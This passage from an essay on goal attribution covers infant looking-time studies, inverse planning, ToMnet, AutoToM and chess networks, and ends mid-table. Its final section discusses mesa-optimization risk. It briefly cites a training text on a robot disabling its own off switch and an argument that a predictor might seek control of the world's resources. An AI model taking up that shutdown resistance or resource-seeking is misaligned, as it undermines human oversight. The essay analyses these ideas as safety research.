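Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animated shape that jumped over a barrier and stopped next to another shape. They repeated the scene until the infants lost interest and then took the barrier away. In one test, the shape jumped as before, though nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight across, which the infants had never seen it do.

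Infants tend to look longer at things that are new or unexpected. If they had registered only the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new. Instead, they looked longer at the familiar jump. Infants expect the straight path only if the earlier jumps were needed to clear a barrier, so they do not simply find jumping interesting.

Inverse planning gives a similar answer. Suppose the straight path takes 4 units of effort, the jump takes 6, and β is 1. The probability of a jump is close to 1 when the barrier is there, because the shape can get across only by jumping, and falls to 0.12 when the barrier is removed.

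Psychologists have long worried about how much looking times can show. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. It found that infants respond both to how new an event looks and to whether it fits what they understand. In the barrier experiment these two influences have opposite effects on looking time, which makes that experiment's result more convincing.

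Csibra and Gergely report that even 9-month-olds can interpret an abstract animated figure. The figure has no limbs or muscles, so if infants understood actions by matching them to movements they could make themselves, they would have nothing to match.

But a route planner does not need information about limbs. The maze planner of Baker and colleagues takes only squares, walls, costs and a goal. Infants begin to move around by themselves at 6 or 7 months, so a 12-month-old has had plenty of practice at getting past furniture. She could use the same planner for the shape. The experiment is therefore a problem for the view that infants reuse their motor systems, but not for the view that they reuse a planner for places and obstacles.

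### An arm that bends the wrong way

In *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008) showed infants aged 6 to 8 months an arm that moved as no human arm can. The infants seemed to attribute a goal to the arm's movements as long as the movements were physically efficient. Southgate and colleagues concluded that infants are unlikely to get the notion of a goal directly from their own experience.

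However, the infants may not have known that the movements were impossible. *Infants Visual Recognition of Pincer Grip Emerges Between 9 and 12 Months* describes the infants as either missing or disregarding the elbow's limits. Longhi (2015) reports that newborns can tell possible from impossible hand movements, but notes that earlier studies with realistic body displays had found no evidence of this ability in infants under 8 or 9 months. If the infants took the arm for an ordinary one, they could have used their own planner for reaching. The result still counts against any account that requires infants to have a motor command for the exact movement they see.

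### Three minutes in sticky mittens

Other experiments suggest that an infant's own actions matter a great deal. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) describes a task that Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. An infant repeatedly watches someone reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The toys then change places. At 6 and 9 months, infants look longer if the person now reaches left for the ball than if she reaches right for the bear, which suggests that they thought she wanted the bear. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for and grasp objects, look equally long at both reaches.

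Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave 3-month-olds Velcro mittens that let them pick up Velcro toys. After this training, the infants looked longer when a person reaching for one toy switched to another, as older infants do, but untrained infants did not. Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, compared 30 infants who used the mittens with 30 who only watched someone else use them, and found that acting had an effect that watching did not. In a further 30 infants, the benefit did not carry over well to a new context.

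These results seem to support simulation theory. In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) investigated what infants learn from the training. They divided 60 infants, on average 3.6 months old, into three equal groups. One group played for three minutes in Velcro mittens that toys stuck to, another wore mittens without Velcro, and the third had no training. All of them then watched an adult reach over a barrier for a ball. Once the barrier was removed, she either reached in the same arc or reached straight for the ball.

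The infants with working mittens looked longer at the needless arch, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The other two groups showed no reliable preference. Skerry and colleagues then gave the training to another 52 infants. The 26 who saw the barrier block the adult's way also looked longer at the arch, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The 26 who saw it standing out of her way showed no preference. The difference between these two groups was only just significant (p = 0.045).

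The infants had no barrier in front of them during the mitten training, so they had no opportunity to learn from it that an arched reach makes sense only when something is in the way. They probably already expected people to act efficiently, and the training helped them apply this expectation to a reach.

Skerry and colleagues use Baker and colleagues' inverse-planning model to work out what the infants might have been missing. They may not have known that a hand can carry off an object it touches, in which case the training taught them about the effects of actions. They may not have thought of objects as likely goals, in which case it changed their prior over goals. Or they may have learned from their own reaching that longer reaches take more effort, which would be information about costs.

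### Infants who succeed without training

In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested the explanation about what actions do. They showed videos to 152 three-month-olds who had no training. In some videos a hand picked up a ball, and in others it only touched the ball, which lit up and made a sound. The table gives the infants' preference for the inefficient reach in standard deviations, where a positive number means they looked longer at that reach.

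| What the infants saw first | Infants | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand reaches over a barrier and picks up the ball | 20 | 0.16 (not reliable) |
| Bare hand does the same | 20 | 0.43 |
| Gloved hand reaches over a barrier, and the ball lights up on contact | 20 | 0.50 |
| The same, but with the barrier out of the way | 20 | −0.28 |
| Hand stops short of the ball, which lights up half a second later | 20 | −0.10 (not reliable) |
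| Repeat: ball lights up on contact | 26 | 0.64 |
| Repeat: hand stops short | 26 | −0.09 (not reliable) |

Untrained infants could therefore judge efficiency when they saw the hand cause something. Liu and colleagues suggest that picking up a ball is confusing because it depends on things an infant cannot see, such as the ball's weight and the force of the grip. Sticky mittens make lifting much simpler, since the toy moves as soon as the mitten touches it. Kiraly (2003) similarly found that young infants attribute a goal to an unfamiliar hand movement if it has a salient effect.

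Woo and colleagues tested the explanation about priors with 117 untrained 3-month-olds. In their first experiment, the person always reached for the same toy in the same place. After the toys changed places, the infants looked for 22 seconds on average both when she reached for the same toy and when she reached to the same place. But when she had reached for one toy in different places, the infants learned to expect her to reach for that toy, and when she had reached to one place whatever was there, they learned to expect her to reach to that place. They made no such inference from passive movements.

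Bayes' rule shows why the infants could not have learned much from the first experiment. Suppose a 3-month-old thinks it equally likely that the person wants the bear and that she wants to reach to the left. Ten reaches to a bear on the left fit both goals equally well, so the probability of each stays at 0.50. Then the bear moves to the right and the person reaches for it there. If a person who wants the bear would do this 95% of the time and a person who wants the left side only 5% of the time, the probability that she wants the bear rises to 0.95. An older infant who already put that probability at 0.90 before the first reach would not have needed this evidence.

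On this account, reaching for things teaches infants that people usually reach for objects. That would change the prior, not the planner.

### How much the mittens show

*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reanalysed the looking times of 650 infants from eight papers. The strongest influences were whether the action had a visible effect on contact and whether the infants saw unambiguous evidence of the goal. In the tests of efficiency, a visible effect on contact increased the preference for the inefficient reach by about 2.2 seconds, and training increased it by about 1.8 seconds. In a more complex analysis that allowed more fully for differences between experiments and papers, neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. All the tests of efficiency came from two papers, one by Skerry and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues, and Elizabeth Spelke co-authored both. The results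 need independent replication before anyone relies heavily on them.

Other evidence about the mittens is mixed. In *The sticky mittens paradigm*, van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first one and noted that most of what we know about the link between manual skill and understanding others in early infancy is descriptive or correlational. In a preregistered study of 96 Swedish 3-month-olds, van den Berg (2022) compared two weeks of daily mittens training with watching and with no training, and found that the mittens did not help the infants reach successfully.

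This last result is about the infants' own reaching, not their understanding of other people's. But if two weeks in mittens do not improve an infant's reaching, three minutes in them seem unlikely to change her view of others by improving her own planner. It is more likely that she learns some fact about hands and objects. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, also allow that the training may work through the conceptual, statistical or causal information it provides, instead of through motor experience itself.

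A simulation theorist can accept this. To plan her own actions, an infant also needs to know what happens when a hand touches a toy and how much effort a long reach takes. If she uses the same planner for other people, learning these facts would improve both her own plans and her understanding of theirs. But a theory of planning would also require these facts, so learning them would improve her understanding of others either way. The mittens experiments can show that an infant has learned something new, but not whether she understands others by using her own planner or a theory of planning.

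An experiment with 10-month-olds is harder for theory theorists to explain. *Shifting goals* reports that infants were trained to use a cane to pull in a toy that was out of reach. They then looked longer when someone used a cane to get a different toy than when she used a different cane. Infants who had only watched someone use the cane did not respond systematically. Using a cane involves planning one action for the sake of another, so it is closer than a simple reach to what an inverse planner does.

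Infants could learn a theory from evidence and still not learn it by watching, because acting may provide better evidence about causes. An infant who moves the cane herself can check whether the toy moves when she pulls and stays still when she doesn't. To test this explanation, researchers could let infants control the cane in another way, such as by kicking, so that they had the same evidence without learning to pull it.

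The untrained 3-month-olds raise a different difficulty for the reuse account, because they expected efficient reaches before they could reach for anything. They may have had a working planner before their arms could carry out its plans. But Liu and colleagues suggest that infants' understanding of other people as causal agents may help them learn to plan their own actions. If so, development runs at least partly in the opposite direction from the one simulation theorists usually describe.

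### Interference between watching and moving

Adults have had years to practise both planning and watching, so evidence that the two share mechanisms might be clearer in adults. Gordon draws on research on motor contagion for evidence that watching a movement can interfere with making one. He cites Blakemore and Frith (2005), who suggested that this contagion could be the first step in a more sophisticated system for inferring goals, and Bouquet and colleagues (2011), who found much stronger interference when the observed movement was directed at a visible goal.

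The second finding suggests that the interference depends on more than the path of the moving arm. But goals attract attention, and people may control their own arms less well when they are attending closely to someone else's. The task also tests movement rather than planning. A more relevant experiment would have people plan a route through one maze while judging where an agent in another maze was going. If the two tasks used the same planner, they should interfere with each other more than either does with an equally difficult task that involves no planning, such as remembering a list of colours.

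### What brain activity can show

Brain imaging has the same limitation. Parts of the premotor and parietal cortex are active both when people act and when they watch others act. In macaques, some parietal neurons respond differently depending on whether the monkey sees something grasped to be eaten or to be moved. Advocates of motor theories take such findings as evidence that people understand actions by reactivating their own motor representations.

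Another set of regions, often called the mentalizing regions, is active when people think about what others believe or want. It includes the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Skerry and colleagues note that some regions outside the motor system respond more strongly to inefficient actions. An inverse planner has to judge efficiency, so this suggests that some inverse planning happens outside the motor system. It does not show that people rely on a theory rather than simulation, because they may use the same regions to plan their own routes. To test this, researchers would have to scan the same people while they planned their own routes and while they watched others act.

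Studies of infants are similarly mixed. *Predicting others' intention involves motor resonance* presents muscle recordings at 6 and 9 months as evidence that infants' own motor systems are involved in predicting what others intend. *Goal representation in the infant brain* found that an anterior parietal region encodes the goals of actions that infants cannot perform, and argues that it does so without a matching motor representation.

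In *An EEG study on the somatotopic organisation of sensorimotor cortex activation*, infants watched people act with their arms or legs. Watching a kick activated the areas for the infants' own arms, not their legs. The infants may have been working out how to get the same result in their own way. This would be a kind of reuse, and more flexible than copying a movement. But an infant who does this must already have some idea of what the kick is meant to achieve. Her motor system might then help her predict what comes next, even if it isn't how she worked out the goal.

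### Planning a movement and choosing what to do

The motor evidence mostly concerns how a body carries out an action, whereas inverse planning concerns which actions make sense given a goal. The two are easy to confuse because what control theorists call an "inverse model" does a kind of forward planning. As Herschbach explains, it takes a goal, such as grasping a cup, and produces motor commands.

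Herschbach analyses a model by Oztop and colleagues in which the observer first guesses the goal, then uses her movement planner to check the guess against the movement she sees. This works for reaches because different targets require different movements. It would not help much with the woman in the street, because running for a bus and running for a letter box require much the same leg movements. The onlooker needs to know where the woman could have gone and how long each route would have taken.

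A person can also use one of the two kinds of planning without the other. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair watches a stranger climb a flight of stairs next to a long ramp. He has no motor commands for climbing stairs. If he planned with his own abilities, the stairs would be impossible and her choice would make no sense. But he can set his planner to treat the stairs as less effort than the ramp, and it will then choose the stairs for her. He would be reusing his planner for routes but not his motor system. He could not have learned from his own climbing how tiring stairs are for her, so he would have to rely on what he knew about people who walk.

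## Predicting a planner without planning

The man in the wheelchair may not need to work out the stranger's route. He has probably seen hundreds of people climb a few stairs to avoid a long ramp, so he could remember what people do. Other observers could avoid planning too. A trained network could infer a goal directly from movements, and a language model could estimate how likely the movements were. Someone may have planned earlier, but the observer doesn't plan while making the inference.

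### Stored policies and scripts

Baker and colleagues' planner produces a policy for each goal, which gives the probability of every action in every square, and an observer could save these policies. Their mazes had at most 153 squares, nine actions and three goals, so a list of 4,131 probabilities would cover one maze. An observer who memorised this list could use it in Bayes' rule and get exactly the same answers as the model.

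The list works only for that maze. In the earlier example, closing the gap lowers a planner's probability for A from 0.77 to 0.50, but an observer using the old list would still say 0.77. Saving a list for every layout soon becomes impractical. If ten squares could each contain a wall, there would be 1,024 layouts and over four million probabilities.

People may also remember scripts, typical sequences of events such as hurrying to a stop, waiting and getting on a bus. An onlooker could learn this script by watching other people, without planning a journey. The script would be enough to explain why the woman in the street is running towards the bus. But suppose roadworks block the pavement and she has to run away from the bus to reach a crossing. An onlooker relying on the script would take this as a sign that she doesn't want the bus, whereas one who planned her route could work out that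 the crossing is on the only route to it.

### Training a network on other agents

Amortized inference does the heavy computation during training, so that each later inference needs little. Researchers train a neural network on many examples of agents' behaviour until it predicts well what the agents will do next. An early example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues designed as an alternative to hand-built models of rational agents (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's past behaviour, a second summarises what the agent has done so far in the present maze, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's behaviour.

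In one experiment, agents moved around 11-by-11 grids that contained randomly placed walls and four objects. Each agent had its own preferences among the objects and planned perfectly by value iteration, the method the maze models use. From an agent's path through one grid, ToMnet predicted which way the agent would go in another grid and which object it would take. Rabinowitz and colleagues then heavily penalized movement for a fifth of the agents. If an agent had made a long trip to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet generally predicted that it would do so again. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain this kind of inference about costs and rewards with a planner, but ToMnet had none and learned to make its predictions from the behavior of agents that did plan.

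ToMnet does not simulate the agents in the reuse sense either, because it makes no decisions of its own. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that their observer does not have to be able to carry out the behaviour it predicts.

ToMnet's approach also works for agents that don't plan. One group of agents had no memory and could see only the squares around them. ToMnet separated these agents into two types that its designers had not known about. One type explored by following walls on its right, and the other by following walls on its left. To distinguish them with an inverse planner, someone would have had to think of wall-following first.

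However, ToMnet's predictions depend on the agents it trained on. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Agents in one population almost always repeated a favourite action, while those in another mixed their actions. The way the agents were generated implies that the chance of an agent's second action matching its first is 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. A network that had learned the first figure would be badly overconfident about agents from the second population. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that networks predicted less well for populations they had not trained on, and that a network trained on both could predict agents from either.

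An inverse planner can make a similar mistake if its β is too high for the agent it is observing. It can compute a new plan when a wall moves, but it cannot recognize a new kind of agent unless its designers have included that kind among its hypotheses.

### Likelihoods from a language model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues combined Bayes' rule with a language model. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that answers multiple-choice questions about characters in stories, some of which also have videos. The program runs in several stages:

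1. A language model extracts the facts and actions from the story and selects the mental states that matter for the question.
2. It proposes a few hypotheses about these states and discards those that fit the story badly.
3. It estimates each probability that Bayes' rule requires, including the probability of an action given a goal and a belief.
4. The program combines the estimates into a probability for each answer. If the result is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or an earlier moment in the story, and tries again.

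In one story, Mark has looked in the stove and the kitchen cabinets and is about to open the microwave. Assuming that he wants a salmon, the program gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks there is one in the microwave, because he would be unlikely to open it if he thought there was no salmon inside.

A typical inverse-planning model would use a planner to get the probability that Mark opens the microwave. The planner would compute the best way to search the kitchen given his beliefs and the effort of walking to each cupboard. AutoToM has no planner. It gives the language model a description of the person's goal, belief and action, tells it to answer A for "Likely" or B for "Unlikely", and uses that judgement to get the likelihood.

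The instructions also contain general statements about people, such as that people act according to their beliefs, and that someone who wants to help is likely to bring an object to where the other person wants it. Theory theorists think people have tacit knowledge of generalisations like these. In AutoToM, some of them are explicit, although the language model also relies on what it learned in training.

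With GPT-4o as the language model, AutoToM answered an average of 80.9% of questions correctly across five sets of tests, while GPT-4o alone answered 63.4%. In the tests that include Mark's story, AutoToM answered 89% of belief questions correctly but only 62% of goal questions, compared with 56% and 32% for GPT-4o alone. Breaking a question into steps for Bayes' rule therefore helped a great deal even without a planner. The comparison covers language models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may benefit less from this method.

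Zhang and colleagues report that the language model can estimate likelihoods badly when several hypotheses are similar. A planner would be most useful in such cases. If one route has a utility of −5 and another has a utility of −6, the softmax rule with β = 1 makes the first 2.7 times as probable. A language model given only a description of the two routes might rate both as likely.

A language model might do something like planning internally before it answers. AutoToM's design shows only that the program does not call a separate planner.

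### When there are too many plans to consider

People may also do less than full inverse planning. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, studied scenes in which an agent could reach the same goal in many ways. The agent walked around a grid collecting coloured parts to make a product, and the grid held several copies of each part. After seeing some of the agent's path, 47 adults in Japan rated how likely it was to be making each of four products.

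Nakahashi and Yamada compared two models. The full inverse-planning model assumes that the agent chose a complete plan at the start and then followed it. If the agent could have collected the parts for a product by a much shorter route, its path is evidence against that product being its goal. The other model adds a bias towards plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far, in practice those with a short distance left to go. Like the heuristic H in the maze experiments, it gives more weight to where the agent has ended up. A product that is now easy to finish can remain plausible even if the agent took a roundabout route.

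The biased model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.92, and the full model's at 0.77. The full model generally did worse when the agent had more types of part left to collect, and so more ways to continue, whereas the biased model did not. In Baker and colleagues' first maze experiment, people did notice when an agent had ignored a shortcut, but there was only one gap to consider. People may stop comparing an agent's path with the alternatives when there are too many.

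Nakahashi and Yamada designed all nine scenes to make the two models give different predictions, so the full model may fit better in ordinary scenes. Some participants also matched the full model more closely than the biased one. And the biased model still involves some planning, because it calculates the length of the possible plans. The experiment is good evidence that many people don't do full inverse planning in scenes like these, but they may still do some planning.

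A more recent experiment favours a model that plans ahead for the other person. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, had participants play a treasure hunt. Participants needed an amulet to reach some of the treasure chests, but did not know which of several wizards had it. Another player on the map did. At each step, participants could pay a little to watch the other player make one move, or pay more to move themselves. Watching was worthwhile only if the other player was likely to go to a useful wizard soon.

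Ying and colleagues' model used A* search to compute what the other player would do for each possible goal. Across 54 versions of the game, the number of steps the model spent watching correlated at 0.83 with the number people spent. On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average and the model for about 3. With two more wizards on the map, both watched for about 7.

This task gave people a good reason to plan for the other player, because they had to decide whether its future moves would be worth paying to see, whereas Nakahashi and Yamada's participants only had to interpret a path. Ying and colleagues compared their model with versions that ignored the other player's mental states or did not weigh watching against exploring, but none of these comparisons tested whether people could have made the same choices using a shortcut instead of the search.

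### Predicting a chess engine

Chess is a harder test for a predictor that doesn't search. Engines such as Stockfish examine huge numbers of continuations, so a network that predicted their choices in new positions would have to get the results of that search some other way.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. One copy of Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to produce the resulting 15 billion estimates. They then trained networks to predict these estimates from the position and the move, without any search. The networks are predictors, because they learned to match another system's estimates. A network can also play by choosing the move with the highest predicted value.

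The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers. But against other programs its rating was 2299, while that version of Stockfish reached 2713. By the usual formula, a player rated 414 lower than an opponent should expect to score about 8% of the points against them.

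The network also had some help from search. In clearly won positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win. This does not affect the main result, since the network had to reach those positions first.

In the earlier chess example, a beginner failed to foresee a master's queen sacrifice because his own planning was too weak. A network like this might predict the sacrifice from the position alone. But it would be predicting Stockfish's move, and a human master will sometimes choose differently. For predicting people, Ruoss and colleagues point to Maia, a set of networks trained on 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels.

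### Look-ahead inside a network

A network with no search program may still have learned to consider future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network that proposes moves with a search program, but the paper studies only the network.

Leela's developers trained this network to play well rather than to predict another player, but the distinction isn't sharp. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela plays against itself using search, and the network learns to match how often the search visited each move. In a narrow sense, the network predicts the results of its own search. It does so to improve its play, an aim that *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) distinguishes from Ruoss and colleagues'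 attempt to reproduce an existing search engine.

Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, then moves a rook to another square to give checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about the square where the rook gives checkmate should affect its decision to move the knight.

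To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied what it had computed for a single square into its processing of the original position. When they did this for the square of the player's second move (the rook's square in the example), the average effect was large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square would have reduced it only to about 37%. They also trained a simple program to identify the player's second move from the network's internal activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

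The evidence covers selected puzzles with one clearly best sequence of moves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence, but that this depends heavily on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a newer Leela network also trained through self-play, and reports that BT4, using no search, won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

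Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead does not always determine the network's choice. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer found the right move but the network output a different one. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described were still present. The later layers seemed to shift the output toward safer moves, and when Sandmann and colleagues weakened this effect, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A predictor could likewise contain working look-ahead and still base its prediction on something else.

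All this evidence comes from a network trained to play, so it doesn't show that Ruoss and colleagues' predictor looks ahead. It does make looking ahead more plausible, because both networks learned from the results of a search. But the predictor might instead have learned a large collection of patterns that usually give the right answer.

### The cost of a shortcut

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how well such a predictor performs on unfamiliar positions. They trained a network the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' largest to predict the move Stockfish would choose. They left out of the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as a board with three white queens. Then they measured how often the network's move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's.

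| Positions | Legal | Same move as Stockfish | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network did almost as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones, so it had not simply memorised positions. In Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a random order, part of the drop in performance reflects the positions themselves, since several opening moves are usually about equally good and the network may pick a different one from Stockfish. This explanation is less convincing for the crowded boards, where the network rarely chose any of Stockfish's ten best moves.

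Testing the network on whole games avoids the problem of equally good moves. Mészáros and colleagues had it play five weakened versions of Stockfish, all of which still searched. In standard chess the network came third of the six, about 115 rating points ahead of level 2 Stockfish. In Chess960 it came fifth, about 124 points behind the level 2 version. The engines could search from the new starting positions as well as from the usual one, but many of the patterns the network relied on were missing.

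On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, the network had almost the same rating in standard chess (1550) as in Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so Chess960's random starting positions hurt both sides. This is only a hypothesis, and they could not control who chose to play the network.

A planner doesn't adapt to everything, either. In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece. Stockfish could not play Horde because its goal is checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues used another engine designed for variants. The network came last against five versions of that engine, but about 96% of its moves were legal and it won 107 of 500 games. A planner has to be given the new goal or rules when they change, whereas a network trained on the old game may still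 play mostly legal moves without them, though it plays badly.

These figures come from one network, much weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues built. A stronger predictor might lose less in Chess960. More varied training games would probably help too, as training on several populations helped ToMnet. But more training would improve the shortcut, and the better results wouldn't show whether the network had begun to plan.

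### Finding out whether a predictor plans

Zhang and colleagues describe their method, AutoToM, as Bayesian inverse planning, although it calls no planner. Baker and colleagues use almost the same name for models that plan for every goal. Both uses make sense if "inverse planning" names a function in Marr's sense rather than the algorithm that computes it.

Tests in new situations can give some evidence about the observer's algorithm. If she keeps giving the old answer after a wall moves, she is probably not planning with the new map. If she gives the right answer, she may have planned, or she may have learned from enough other mazes to recognise what usually happens. The chess network gave good answers in unfamiliar puzzles, but that did not settle which of the two it was doing.

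To find out whether a predictor plans, researchers would have to look inside it, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. Suppose a network like ToMnet is inferring the goal of an agent that might be heading for A, B or C. If the network does inverse planning by actually planning, it should represent a route to each goal, including the two it rejects. Changing its representation of a square on the route to B should then change its estimate of how likely the agent is to want B. A network that had learned a direct link between movements and goals might represent none of these routes.

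The same distinction applies to people, whose brains are much harder to alter in this way. If an onlooker's brain represented a route to the letter box while he decided that the woman wanted the bus, that would be evidence that he had planned for both goals. It still wouldn't show whether he had used the same planner he uses to catch his own bus.

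## Whether a predictor that plans contains an optimizer

A network that represented a route to every goal it was considering would be searching for good routes to places it had no use for. Researchers in AI safety worry about trained systems that search for ways to achieve objectives nobody gave them, and a system trained only to predict might seem free of that risk. But people, companies and chess engines all pursue objectives, and a short argument suggests that anything that predicts them well must do some of the same work:

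1. To predict a competent agent in new situations, a system has to compute what would serve the agent's goals there.
2. That computation is a search scored by an objective.
3. Whatever contains such a search contains an optimizer.
4. So an accurate predictor of optimizers contains an optimizer.

The maze model of Baker and colleagues works as the first two premises describe. It can predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar maze because it searches for efficient routes to each possible goal. This shows that a predictor can work this way, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that every accurate predictor must.

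### Finding the best option without a search

Suppose a baker sells 100 − p loaves a day at a price of p pence, and each loaf costs her 20 pence to make. Her daily profit is (p − 20) × (100 − p). An observer who assumes that she wants the highest profit could calculate the profit at every price and find that it peaks at 60 pence. He could also use the rule that the best price is halfway between the cost of a loaf and 100 pence, the price at which nobody buys. If flour gets more expensive and a loaf costs 40 pence to make, the rule gives 70 pence. He has then computed what serves the baker's goal in a new situation without comparing any options, so the second premise is false in this case. Similarly, a physicist can use Snell's law to predict the path of a light ray without comparing possible paths.

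Somebody had to derive the rule, of course. In a trained network, the training process could do that work in advance. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this process the base optimizer, because it searches among possible settings of the network for those that perform well. They ask when the base optimizer should do all the work and when it should produce a network that searches for itself. They measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of options. Suppose training has P bits to spend and the network will face N situations, each requiring a completely different policy. The optimization applied to each situation is then

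(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Here x is the number of bits the network supplies through its own search, and f(x) is how much training it takes to produce a network that can supply them.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training to learn. A network that learns to supply 20 bits of search then uses all 1,000. If there are only 10 situations, training alone would have given each of them 100 bits, so learning to search is worse. If there are 200, training alone would have given each only 5 bits, and the 20 bits from search are four times as many.

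Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Real situations overlap, which helps a network that has only learned patterns. The researchers expected a penalty on running time to favour ready-made rules, but thought that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The evidence since then is mixed. Ruoss and colleagues' predictor reached grandmaster level in fast games without a search program, while Leela's network seems to have learned some look-ahead.

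Predicting what an agent will say may take even less. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training texts most influenced a language model's answers, including some in which the model played a role. One influential text for a model with 52 billion parameters explained why a robot sent to fetch coffee would want to disable its own off switch. The paper concluded that imitation was enough to explain the role-playing, without supposing that the model planned. This conclusion is reasonable for those examples, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable models trained since.

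The first two premises are therefore not necessarily true. They may still hold for many predictors because search is a good way to handle varied situations, which is why the third premise matters.

### What the definition of an optimizer covers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition concerns the system's algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer, rather than the cap, searched for a way to do this.

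They count planning algorithms as optimizers. The planner in the maze model is one, because in every square it compares the available actions by the cost still to come. The maze model therefore contains an optimizer in the plain sense of having one as a part.

Their warnings, however, are about whole networks. They call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is whatever criterion it uses to select between possible outputs. They add that "mesa-optimizer" doesn't refer to a subsystem or a "subagent" inside the network. A maze model with three possible goals runs its planner on each goal in turn, but it doesn't use any of those goals as the criterion for selecting its own output, which is a probability for each goal. Finding a good route to B may even help the model infer that the agent isn't going to B.

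Read literally, the general definition of an optimizer covers the whole maze model, since the model searches internally for plans that score well. The definition of a mesa-objective seems to exclude it. A passage on modelling humans supports the narrower reading. In it, Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system that can reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize, "resulting in a mesa-optimizer". If reasoning about optimization had already made the system a mesa-optimizer, no reuse would be necessary. They also acknowledge that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, but an inverse planner is a fairly clear case in which search isn't sufficient.

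An inverse planner does apply one standard to every goal, which is how well the goal fits the observed actions. The maze model calculates this fit for every goal on its list. The program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues comes closer to searching for a good fit, because it drops poor hypotheses and revises others. If such a program as a whole is an optimizer, its objective is to explain what the agent did, not to reach the agent's goal.

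Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the objective of predicting accurately could be dangerous in itself. A very good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention. If part of it makes these decisions to improve accuracy, that part might find that controlling the world's resources would make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only have affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of its own actions would therefore extend no further than that computation, even if it had a detailed model of the outside world for predicting people. This reply is convincing for a program that chooses which square of a maze to examine next, but less so for a system that regularly receives the results of its earlier outputs as new data.

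### Computing, selecting and acting

A system can compute the best action for an objective without using that objective to select its output, and it can select an output without acting on it. The delivery robot that steers itself and also predicts pedestrians illustrates the difference:

| System and objective | Computes the best action for it | Selects its output by it | Acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
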